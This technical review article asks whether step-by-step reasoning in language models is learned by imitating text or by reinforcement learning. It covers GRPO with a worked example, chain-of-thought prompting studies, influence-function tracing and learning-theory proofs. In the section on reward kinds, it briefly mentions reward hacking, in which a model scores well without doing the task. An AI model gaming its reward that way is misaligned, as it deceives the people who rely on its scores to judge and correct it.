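# Whether multi-step reasoning in language models is learned by imitation or needs credit assignment

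## Two ways to train a model to reason in steps

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

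Given the problem 4 + 3 × 5, a model can write the answer immediately, or it can write "3 × 5 = 15, 4 + 15 = 19". Researchers call the intermediate steps a chain of thought, and models solve many more problems when they write one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of the same name, notes that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", can get a model to write these steps.

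A model could learn to write steps that work in at least four ways, though people often pose the question as a choice between copying and trial and error. A base model may pick up the habit by predicting ordinary text, which already contains worked solutions, such as those in textbooks and forum answers. Developers may train it further on reasoning traces, which are chains of thought that a person or a stronger model wrote as examples. They may train it on its own attempts after discarding those with wrong answers. Or they may use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts and training makes each one more or less likely depending on its reward.

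Most reasoning models are trained with several of these methods, which is a large part of why the question is hard to answer. DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand traces, then with RL, then on a filtered set of sampled solutions, then with RL again. It trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the base model, without any traces first. But even R1-Zero started with whatever its base model had learned from ordinary text.

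### Imitation

Training by imitation takes a text as given and makes the model more likely to write it. For a problem $x$ and a demonstrated solution with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the demonstrated token given the problem and the demonstrated tokens before it. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the loss is near zero when the model already assigns each demonstrated token a probability near 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Base models are trained with this loss on their whole corpus. Training with it on chosen examples is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

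The solution "3 × 5 = 15, 4 + 15 = 19" has eleven tokens if each number and symbol counts as one. Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to ten of them but only 0.2 to the opening "3", because it tends to work from left to right and start with the 4. The opening token then adds 1.61 to the loss, and each of the others adds about 0.11. That one token accounts for about 60% of the loss and receives most of the correction. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post on the website of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the same effect, in which the model moves toward each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to write it.

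The formula doesn't depend on whether 19 is the right answer. A trace ending in 18 would train the model to write 18, and the formula would treat an unnecessary step in the middle the same way as the step that solved the problem.

### Learning from a reward

Feng's *Training LLMs using RL* introduces the alternative with a story about a fifth grader who solves problems and writes each answer in a blank. A machine marks only the blank, and nobody looks at her scratch work. If the answer is right, someone nudges every neuron in her brain in the direction that makes what she just did more likely. If it is wrong, they nudge every neuron in the opposite direction.

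In symbols, the aim is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$, where $y$ now runs over all the attempts the model could make and $R$ is the reward for the finished attempt. The grade of a given attempt does not change when the parameters do. The parameters matter only through the probabilities of the attempts, so differentiating $J$ means differentiating those. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the result into an average over attempts that the model itself samples, and because the probability of an attempt is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm splits into a sum:

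$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

This is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL term for the model being trained). To use it, one samples some attempts, computes the parameter change that would make each attempt's tokens more likely, multiplies that change by the attempt's reward, and averages the results. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces it to two factors, a direction that makes a token more likely and a number for how good the outcome was.

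Imitation uses the same direction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, writes SFT and several kinds of RL as one formula, in which the methods differ in the source of the text and the coefficient on each token. SFT uses someone else's text and a coefficient that is always 1, while the policy gradient uses the model's own text and the reward as the coefficient. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, wrong attempts don't contribute to the update, and the model imitates the correct solutions it has just sampled. This is very close to rejection fine-tuning, which samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains on them by imitation.

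In practice, the two methods usually differ by a baseline, a typical reward subtracted from each $R$. Gradient estimates from a handful of attempts are noisy, and subtracting the baseline reduces the noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible attempts sum to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect on average. An attempt with a below-average reward then has a negative coefficient, so training makes it less likely. The difference between an attempt's reward and the baseline is called its advantage.

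### Four attempts at one sum

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1, samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and scores each against a baseline taken from the group. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), instead trains a second network of similar size to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. GRPO saves the memory that network would need.

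$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full method also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither matters for the example. Suppose the model makes four attempts at 4 + 3 × 5, and a checker gives 1 for a final answer of 19 and 0 for anything else.

| Attempt | Text | Reward | Advantage of every token |
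|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 5 = 15, 4 + 15 = 19 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 3 × 5 = 15, 4 + 15 = 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 4 + 3 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 4 + 3 = 7, 7 × 5 = 30 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that when rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $\mu$ of attempts are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.433 here. Attempt A therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This is the population standard deviation, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) uses; code that divides by $G-1$ would give +1.5 and −0.5.) Each attempt's number then multiplies every token in that attempt.

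This is unfair to attempt B, whose only mistake is the last token, because its correct step "3 × 5 = 15" also gets −0.58. But the same step gets +1.73 in A. Both attempts write it in the same place after the same text, so the two values add up to +1.15, and the update makes the correct first step more likely. "4 + 3 = 7" occurs only in failures and gets a total of −1.15. Each grade applies to a whole attempt, but comparing attempts helps separate good steps from bad ones. This works better over many groups, since a step that tends to lead to right answers appears more often among the successes. Feng describes the basic estimator as unbiased, with a variance that can be enormous. An attempt that writes "3 × 5 = 14, 4 + 14 = 19" contains two errors that cancel out, and GRPO would reinforce both.

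Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. It gives a lone success among $G$ attempts an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 in the example but 3.87 in a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops both this division and GRPO's division by the length of each attempt. The advantages in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert points out that the original rule gives more weight to problems on which nearly all or nearly none of the attempts succeed, but that those with few successes may be the hard problems where the model learns the most from one success.

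Imitation would instead treat attempt A as a written solution to the same sum and give every token a coefficient of +1. It uses no group and no checker, and the faulty start "4 + 3 = 7" becomes less likely only because the demonstrated start takes probability away from it. The difference matters most on a problem that the model almost never solves. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, a group of four attempts contains a right answer about 0.4% of the time. In all other groups, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal, whereas a written solution provides one the first time the model trains on it.

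Imitation also leaves a gap, because a model that trains only on solutions like A never practises continuing from "4 + 3 = 7", although it may well write that step itself. Thinking Machines warns that such errors compound. After one mistake that the teacher never makes, the model is in a situation its training did not cover, and each further token can take it further from what it has seen.

### Exploration and credit assignment

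The example involves two separate processes, exploration and credit assignment. Exploration is sampling varied attempts, some of which may contain solutions that no example showed. In GRPO, the model explores by drawing tokens at random according to its probabilities, which is why A and C start differently. Credit assignment is working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and defines it as estimating, from limited experience, how much a given action affected the result. The survey excludes the similarly named problem of dividing responsibility among a network's parameters, which imitation and RL both handle in the same way, by computing gradients.

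A standard way to assign credit in RL is to measure how much each step changes the expected reward. One of the four attempts succeeded. Half of those that began with "3 × 5 = 15" succeeded, while none of those that began with "4 + 3 = 7" did. Going by these very small samples, the right first step raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, and the wrong one lowered it from 0.25 to 0. In attempt B, writing 18 instead of 19 then lowered it from 0.5 to 0. GRPO doesn't measure these changes and gives each attempt a single number.

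How much that matters depends partly on the length of the reasoning chain. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts a typical chain at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for the shorter chains.

A method can have exploration without much credit assignment, or detailed feedback without exploration.

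| Method | Who writes the text | Coefficient on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of traces | A person or another model | 1 throughout |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 |
| GRPO on final answers | The model | One advantage per attempt, positive or negative |
| On-policy distillation | The model | A separate score per token, from a stronger model |

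On-policy distillation, by contrast, uses a stronger "teacher" model to score each token a smaller model writes. In an example from Thinking Machines, the small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. This feedback is much more detailed than a single score at the end, but it measures disagreement with the teacher, which is not quite the same as measuring which tokens caused the failure.

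Imitating traces also gives the model a target for every token, but these targets don't show which parts of the trace mattered. The model being trained does no exploration, although if the trace came from a model trained with RL, that model explored during its own training. For cases where problems with checked answers are scarce, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* using rewards for whole attempts to train models that can discover better behaviour, and token-by-token teaching to pass on what they found.

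The two parts affect each other because each update changes the probabilities used to sample the next attempts. Shen and colleagues list shrinking variety within the group as one of GRPO's failures. If all four attempts start to look like A, there are no differences between them to compare.

### Kinds of reward, and pass@k

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. For R1-Zero's mathematics problems, a program compared the answer, written in a fixed format, with the known one; for programming problems, it ran the code against tests. The model also received a format reward, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning between set markers. Rewards that a program can compute this way are called verifiable rewards, and RL that uses them is called RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they were open to reward hacking, in which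 a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

A process reward grades individual steps. In *DeepSeekMath*, a trained model scores each step, the method normalises those scores across the whole group, and each token receives the sum of the scores from its own step onward. Suppose the grader accepts both steps of A, only the first step of B, and nothing in C or D. The tokens of "3 × 5 = 15" in attempt B then get +0.52, compared with −0.58 under the outcome reward, and the tokens of its faulty addition get −0.77. Process rewards require someone to decide what counts as a good step. A grader that checked only the arithmetic would reward "7 × 5 = 35" in attempt C because it is true, even though the solution could no longer be correct by that point.

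To compare models before and after training, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with $p = 0.25$ on every problem would score 25% with one attempt, 68% with four and 99% with sixteen. A model that always solves the same quarter of the problems and never solves the rest would score 25% at every $k$. Pass@k at high $k$ therefore gives a rough idea of how many problems exploration could solve, provided that correct answers are hard to guess. When every answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a model that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

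## Prompting experiments on models trained only to predict text

A base model has learned only by imitation, with no reward for right answers. If it can solve problems by writing out steps, predicting text must be enough to teach some multi-step reasoning. The simplest test is to change the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue, without changing the model's parameters.

### Scratchpads

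Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers before writing each token. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't spend longer on a hard problem than on an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) therefore let models write in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Each result stays in the text, where the model can use it for the next step.

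Nye and colleagues gave a 137-billion-parameter model, pretrained on web pages and dialogue, four examples of evaluating a polynomial, with no extra training. It got 8.8% of new polynomials right when the examples showed only the answer, and 20.1% when they also showed the value of each term. In most of their experiments, though, they trained models to write out intermediate steps, which they called a scratchpad. Above a certain size, models trained on sums of up to eight digits could add with a scratchpad, while models without one failed even at 1 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

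On short Python programs, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy from 11% to 26.5%, but only after Nye and colleagues relaxed the scoring. Strict scoring would have put the model near zero because its last line kept the program's own variable name where the examples had switched to "output". As a next step, they suggested using RL to teach models to use the scratchpad, with a reward for right answers that shrinks as the scratchpad gets longer.

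### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced these formal traces with ordinary sentences. They wrote eight word problems with solutions and put them in the prompt before a new problem, without fine-tuning any model. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt would give only the answer, 11, but they first explained that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. They used the same eight examples for four sets of arithmetic problems. For a fifth set, they took four problems with solutions from that set's training data. For commonsense and symbol-manipulation tasks, they wrote the steps by hand.

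Their best-known results are for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Model | Parameters | Solved, examples with answers only | Solved, examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, later version (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
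| GPT-3, later version | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The largest PaLM model scored slightly higher than the 55% achieved by a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions and combined with a second network to choose among its attempts. These scores are low by current standards, since models now solve nearly all of GSM8K and AI systems have proved open conjectures in mathematics. But the difference between the last two columns still matters.

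How much writing out steps helps depends heavily on model size. The smallest models did slightly worse when they wrote steps, which Wei and colleagues found were fluent but illogical. They estimated that steps begin to help at around 100 billion parameters. That threshold seems more specific to the models of 2022 than a general rule, since PaLM already gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, released in 2023, also does better when it writes steps.

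To find out what the steps contribute, Wei and colleagues changed the examples in three ways. They replaced the sentences with a bare equation, replaced them with a row of dots as long as the equation, or moved them after the answer. These are LaMDA's results at 137 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier problems:

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
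| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 43.6% |

Prompting for an equation helped on the easier problems, where the equation follows almost directly from the question, but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation, the model multiplied the minutes by the percentage and wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The left side happens to equal 9, the right total, but the model got the sum wrong too. Prompted for sentences, it first worked out that the second score was 5, then added the two scores.

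The dots test whether extra computation is enough, because the model runs through its layers again for every dot. They made no difference. But a row of dots as long as the equation is much shorter than a worded solution, and the model wasn't trained to use dots, so this result shows only that extra tokens don't help automatically. The last variation, which puts the steps after the answer, is more informative. A model writes from left to right, so those steps can't affect the answer. If worked examples helped only by making the model draw on relevant knowledge, they should have helped in either order, but they helped only when the steps came first.

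### How little the prompt has to supply

The eight examples might still have taught the model how to solve such problems. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed them and began the answer with "Let's think step by step". After the model had written its steps, a second prompt asked for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, the later GPT-3 version that Wei and colleagues also used, adding the phrase raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step word problems.

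The phrase "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic. Even the single word "First," reached 77.3% accuracy on MultiArith, while "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%. A plausible reading is that the useful openings make a worked solution the likely continuation, and that the model can already write one.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, kept the worked examples in the prompt but made their reasoning invalid. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, leaving 39. The altered one computes how many more chocolates the sister has, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% when the examples had no steps, 48.5% with correct steps and 39.5% with invalid steps. When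 the model got the answer right after invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid.

Other changes reduced accuracy much more. Shuffling the order of the steps lowered it to 23.1%, and replacing their content with numbers and phrases unrelated to the question lowered it to 11.0%, below the score without steps. The examples seem mainly to show that a solution starts from the facts in the question and proceeds in order. This applies to examples in a prompt, not to fine-tuning on corrupted traces, which changes the model itself.

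Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, used no examples or special phrases. They gave base models a question in a plain question-and-answer format and changed only how the software chose the first token. Normally, the software picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. They instead tried each of the ten most likely first tokens and decoded greedily from there.

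One question asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The most likely continuation from PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, was "$60.00", which is wrong. Starting from the model's tenth choice of first token instead led to a worked calculation and the right answer, $64. To choose among the ten continuations without knowing the answer, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices for each token of the answer, and took the continuation with the largest average gap. The average gap was 0.029 for "$60.00" and 0.994 for the answer from the worked calculation.

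"Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting" tested a method that starts a response from each of the model's ten most likely first tokens, then uses the model's confidence to choose among the answers. This raised PaLM-2 Large's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Random sampling with a majority vote over ten attempts reached only 40.6%, because the first token nearly always began a direct answer. So the base model could already write useful steps but rarely started to. Later training may work partly by making it more likely to start.

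### Which of these models had further training

These results are evidence about imitation only if the models had no training beyond predicting text, and several of them did. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues note that published descriptions of the instruction data show no special focus on multi-step reasoning, but also that the details of the models' training data were not public. The experiment with invalid steps, which relies mainly on text-davinci-002, shows that the ability was there before the prompt, but not which stage of training produced it. Wang, Min and colleagues also ran that experiment on PaLM, and all their models kept over 90% of their score on a measure of whether the intermediate results were right.

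PaLM is a better case, because its first version had no instruction tuning, as *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 from 2020. The results for models that had only been pretrained are:

| Base model | What brought out the steps | Problems | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | Eight worked examples | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
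| PaLM 540B | "Let's think step by step" | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |
| Original GPT-3 175B | Eight worked examples | MultiArith | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| Original GPT-3 175B | "Let's think step by step" | MultiArith | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| PaLM-2 Large | A different first token | GSM8K | 34.8% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | A different first token | GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% |

Wang, Min and colleagues report that, in preliminary tests, worked examples gave the original GPT-3 little advantage over ordinary ones. This differs from Kojima and colleagues' result, perhaps because Wang, Min and colleagues used GSM8K and questions that require combining facts, whereas Kojima and colleagues used the easier MultiArith. By either group's results, the original GPT-3 was much weaker than PaLM.

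These base models received no reward for reasoning, so at least some of their ability to write useful steps came from next-token prediction. PaLM and the original GPT-3 are especially good evidence because their training data predates the spread of chain-of-thought prompting, whereas models from 2023 onward may have been trained on reasoning traces that other models wrote. Many of the solutions people publish are the ones that worked after other approaches failed, so a model that imitates them benefits from human trial and error.

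Instruction tuning seems to have helped GPT-3 respond to a request for steps more than it improved the steps. On MultiArith, text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-tuned version, solved 47.8% of problems with "Let's think step by step", compared with 19.0% for the original GPT-3. With eight worked examples, it solved 36.8%, compared with 44.3% for the original. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI hasn't published enough information to establish why text-davinci-002 beat both by a wide margin.

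### Why ordinary text could be enough

Writing out steps can help a model that has only learned to predict text, even though the steps add no information about the problem. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that the steps help because of how text is organised. Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect "France's capital" directly to an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can answer using two associations it has seen often.

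In terms of probability, let $A$ be what the model knows, $C$ what it wants to know and $B$ something in between. If $A$ tells us nothing more about $C$ once we know $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

A model can estimate both factors on the right if $A$ often appears with $B$, and $B$ with $C$, in its training data, even when $A$ and $C$ never appear together.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that this helps in a simple case, a chain of variables in which the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. The proof assumes that training also pulls every estimate part of the way toward an even split between the possible values. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 0 or 1, that $B$ matches $A$ 90% of the time and that $C$ matches $B$ 90% of the time. Then $C$ matches $A$ with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the model learns 0.86 instead of 0.9 because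 of this pull, going through $B$ gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76. This is too low, but closer than the direct estimate, which is 0.5 because the training data never shows $A$ and $C$ together. In this example, each further link moves the indirect estimate closer to 0.5.

To test whether a real language model would behave this way, they created artificial worlds as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each of their ten nets had 100 variables with values of 0 or 1, and 100 arrows placed at random. They made the dependencies fairly strong, because otherwise a model could do well by learning only how often each variable is 1. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each net.

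Each sample listed only some of a net's variables, in random order, with one per line in the form "X42=1". To make a sample, a program picked a variable at random, included everything within a few arrows of it, and then dropped about a fifth of those variables. For each net, the program also chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never put both members of a pair in the same sample. The test was to predict one member of a pair from the other.

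Prystawski and colleagues compared several ways of having the model estimate a probability. The model gave the probability immediately, after filling in the best intermediate variables (chosen by the researchers), or after generating its own intermediate variables until it reached the target. It could do the last because every training sample named its final variable at the top, so the model had learned to write lists that end at a given target. As a control, the researchers also had it fill in irrelevant variables.

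When the model was trained on local samples, its answers were more accurate after either kind of relevant steps than when it answered immediately, and the steps it generated itself worked about as well as the ideal ones. Steps through irrelevant variables did not help. The immediate answers stayed close to the target's overall frequency, as if the model had not used the information it was given.

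The benefit disappeared when Prystawski and colleagues changed the training data. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, writing steps did no better than answering immediately. In another condition, the samples still showed small groups of variables, but the groups came from a different net, so the variables that appeared together had little effect on one another. The model then never learned reliable links to chain together. Only 34% of the lists it wrote contained enough variables to account for all the influence between the given variable and the target, compared with 70% when it was trained on the correct groups.

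Writing intermediate steps also reduced the amount of training data needed. When trained on local samples, a model that wrote its own steps closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that trained on nearly complete samples, including the test pairs, and answered without writing steps needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy.

The experiment is direct evidence that imitation can be sufficient. The models were trained only to predict the next token, with no reward and no example of inference across a held-out pair, yet they wrote steps that connected the two variables. But this reasoning only links known associations. A proof or a competition problem also requires choosing, from many valid steps, one that leads to a solution, and the Bayes nets hardly test that. Prystawski and colleagues limit the result to simple worlds of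 this kind and consider it most relevant to prompts without worked examples.

### Tracing answers to documents

Real pretraining data is too large to control in this way, but researchers can estimate which documents affected a given answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The exact method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the answers, which is far too expensive. They used an approximation called an influence function:

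$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's response, $L$ is the loss on document $x$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates how giving the document slightly more weight in training would shift the parameters, and how that shift would change the probability of the response. Ruis and colleagues used it to rank 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution to a linear equation.

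The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the larger model. For the reasoning questions, it appeared only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, although the sample did contain answers to many of the arithmetic steps. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence slope questions with different numbers. Many of these documents explained the method or carried it out in code. For the larger model, such a document appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions.

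One would expect this if the models had learned procedures from text instead of looking up stored answers. The evidence has several gaps, though. The 5 million documents are a small sample, and the models might depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider that unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. Some of the similarity between questions came from the formatting of the steps. The responses also came from versions of the models that Cohere had fine-tuned on instructions, but the analysis covered only pretraining documents, so it can't show how much of the step-by-step style came from fine-tuning.

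Code was strongly overrepresented among the influential documents, whether they made a response more or less likely. This fits a common conjecture that training on code helps models write chains of thought, though *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* says the conjecture still needs thorough testing. Experiments that change the training data come closer to such a test. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves different skills depending on the algorithm. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extends this to larger models, which learn better from ordinary language, code and mathematics after brief training on such abstract data. Neither result is directly about chains of thought, but in both cases the models learned something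 procedural from data that contained no facts or worked answers to memorise.

### Long problems and hard ones

Most of the problems in these experiments take only a few steps, and accuracy often falls quickly as they get longer. In one of Wei and colleagues' tasks, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. After examples with two-word names, the largest PaLM model solved about 99% of new two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Wang and Zhou found a similar decline without prompts. With their method, PaLM-2 Large could tell whether a coin was still heads up 94% of the time after two possible flips, but only 57% after three and 55% after four. Guessing would give about 50%. The model often wrote out each flip but lost track of which side was up. In longer arithmetic, it tended to work from left to right and ignore the order of operations, which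 would turn 4 + 3 × 5 into 7 × 5.

Models can also reach a correct answer and then make it wrong by adding an unnecessary step. Kojima and colleagues describe a problem about a restaurant where 7 adults pay $5 each and 8 children eat free. The model correctly calculated $35, then added the 8 children and answered $43.

Small error rates matter more as chains get longer. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets through 5 steps about 95% of the time and through 100 steps about 37% of the time. Sampling 40 attempts and taking the most common answer raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4%, but this method works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads grow with the computation and become harder to use reliably, and that they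 don't check whether each step follows from the last. The chains in the prompting experiments are far shorter than the 10,000 tokens or more that Zhang's survey gives for hard competition mathematics.

A failed prompt is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. Prompting results are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do. A base model that fails a hard problem may be unable to solve it, or it may solve it once in a thousand attempts, in which case RL could find and reinforce the solution. Telling these cases apart takes many sampled answers to the same problem, a method researchers have since used to compare base models with models trained by RL.

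## Proofs about learning from worked steps and from final answers

Prompting shows what a trained model can do, but little about how hard the ability was to learn or whether the model would have learned it faster from other data. Learning theorists study these questions by fixing a set of possible models and a kind of training data, then proving how many examples or how much computing time a learner needs. Several groups have compared training on problems with every step written out with training on problems with only the final answer. To make the proofs possible, they use artificial tasks and very simple models, often single-layer or purely linear.

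### When the steps are shown

In classical supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the right output. No algorithm can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function from such pairs. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that this limit does not apply when the examples also contain the steps of the computation. Each token is then both the label for the text before it and part of the input for the text after it.

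Worked steps can help even a very weak model. Malach proves that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset of worked steps from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. A linear predictor scores every possible next token with a weighted sum over the text so far and writes the token with the highest score. It can't compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, in one step, but it can with one intermediate token. It first writes $a = 1$ if $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1.5$ (both bits are 1) and $a = 0$ otherwise. It then writes 1 if $x_1 + x_2 - 2a \geq 0.5$. Both sums are linear, but choosing a token between them is a nonlinear operation, which makes XOR possible.

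This result depends on a dataset of worked steps. Somebody has to write those steps in a form the model can follow, and a task may require a great many of them. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity, and shows that it can be traded off against other requirements. For parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), a richer set of models needs fewer intermediate tokens but more examples or computation. In an experiment, a 775-million-parameter network without the attention mechanism of transformers learned four-digit multiplication from worked examples about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained for arithmetic.

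Malach allows a different predictor at each position, so the number of examples needed grows with the length of the chain. A language model uses the same parameters for every token, and Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their setup, one unknown rule generates each token from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. After $T$ steps, the last token is the answer.

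Suppose there are a million candidate rules, one of them correct, and the learner picks any rule that gives the right answer on all its examples. A rule that gets more than 1% of problems wrong has at most a $0.99^{2000}$ chance, about two in a billion, of answering 2,000 random examples correctly. The chance that any of the million does so is at most about 0.2%. The length of the chain doesn't affect this bound, because running a rule for more steps doesn't create new rules. The argument also works if the learner sees only final answers, so in this simple case the answers contain enough information to identify a good rule.

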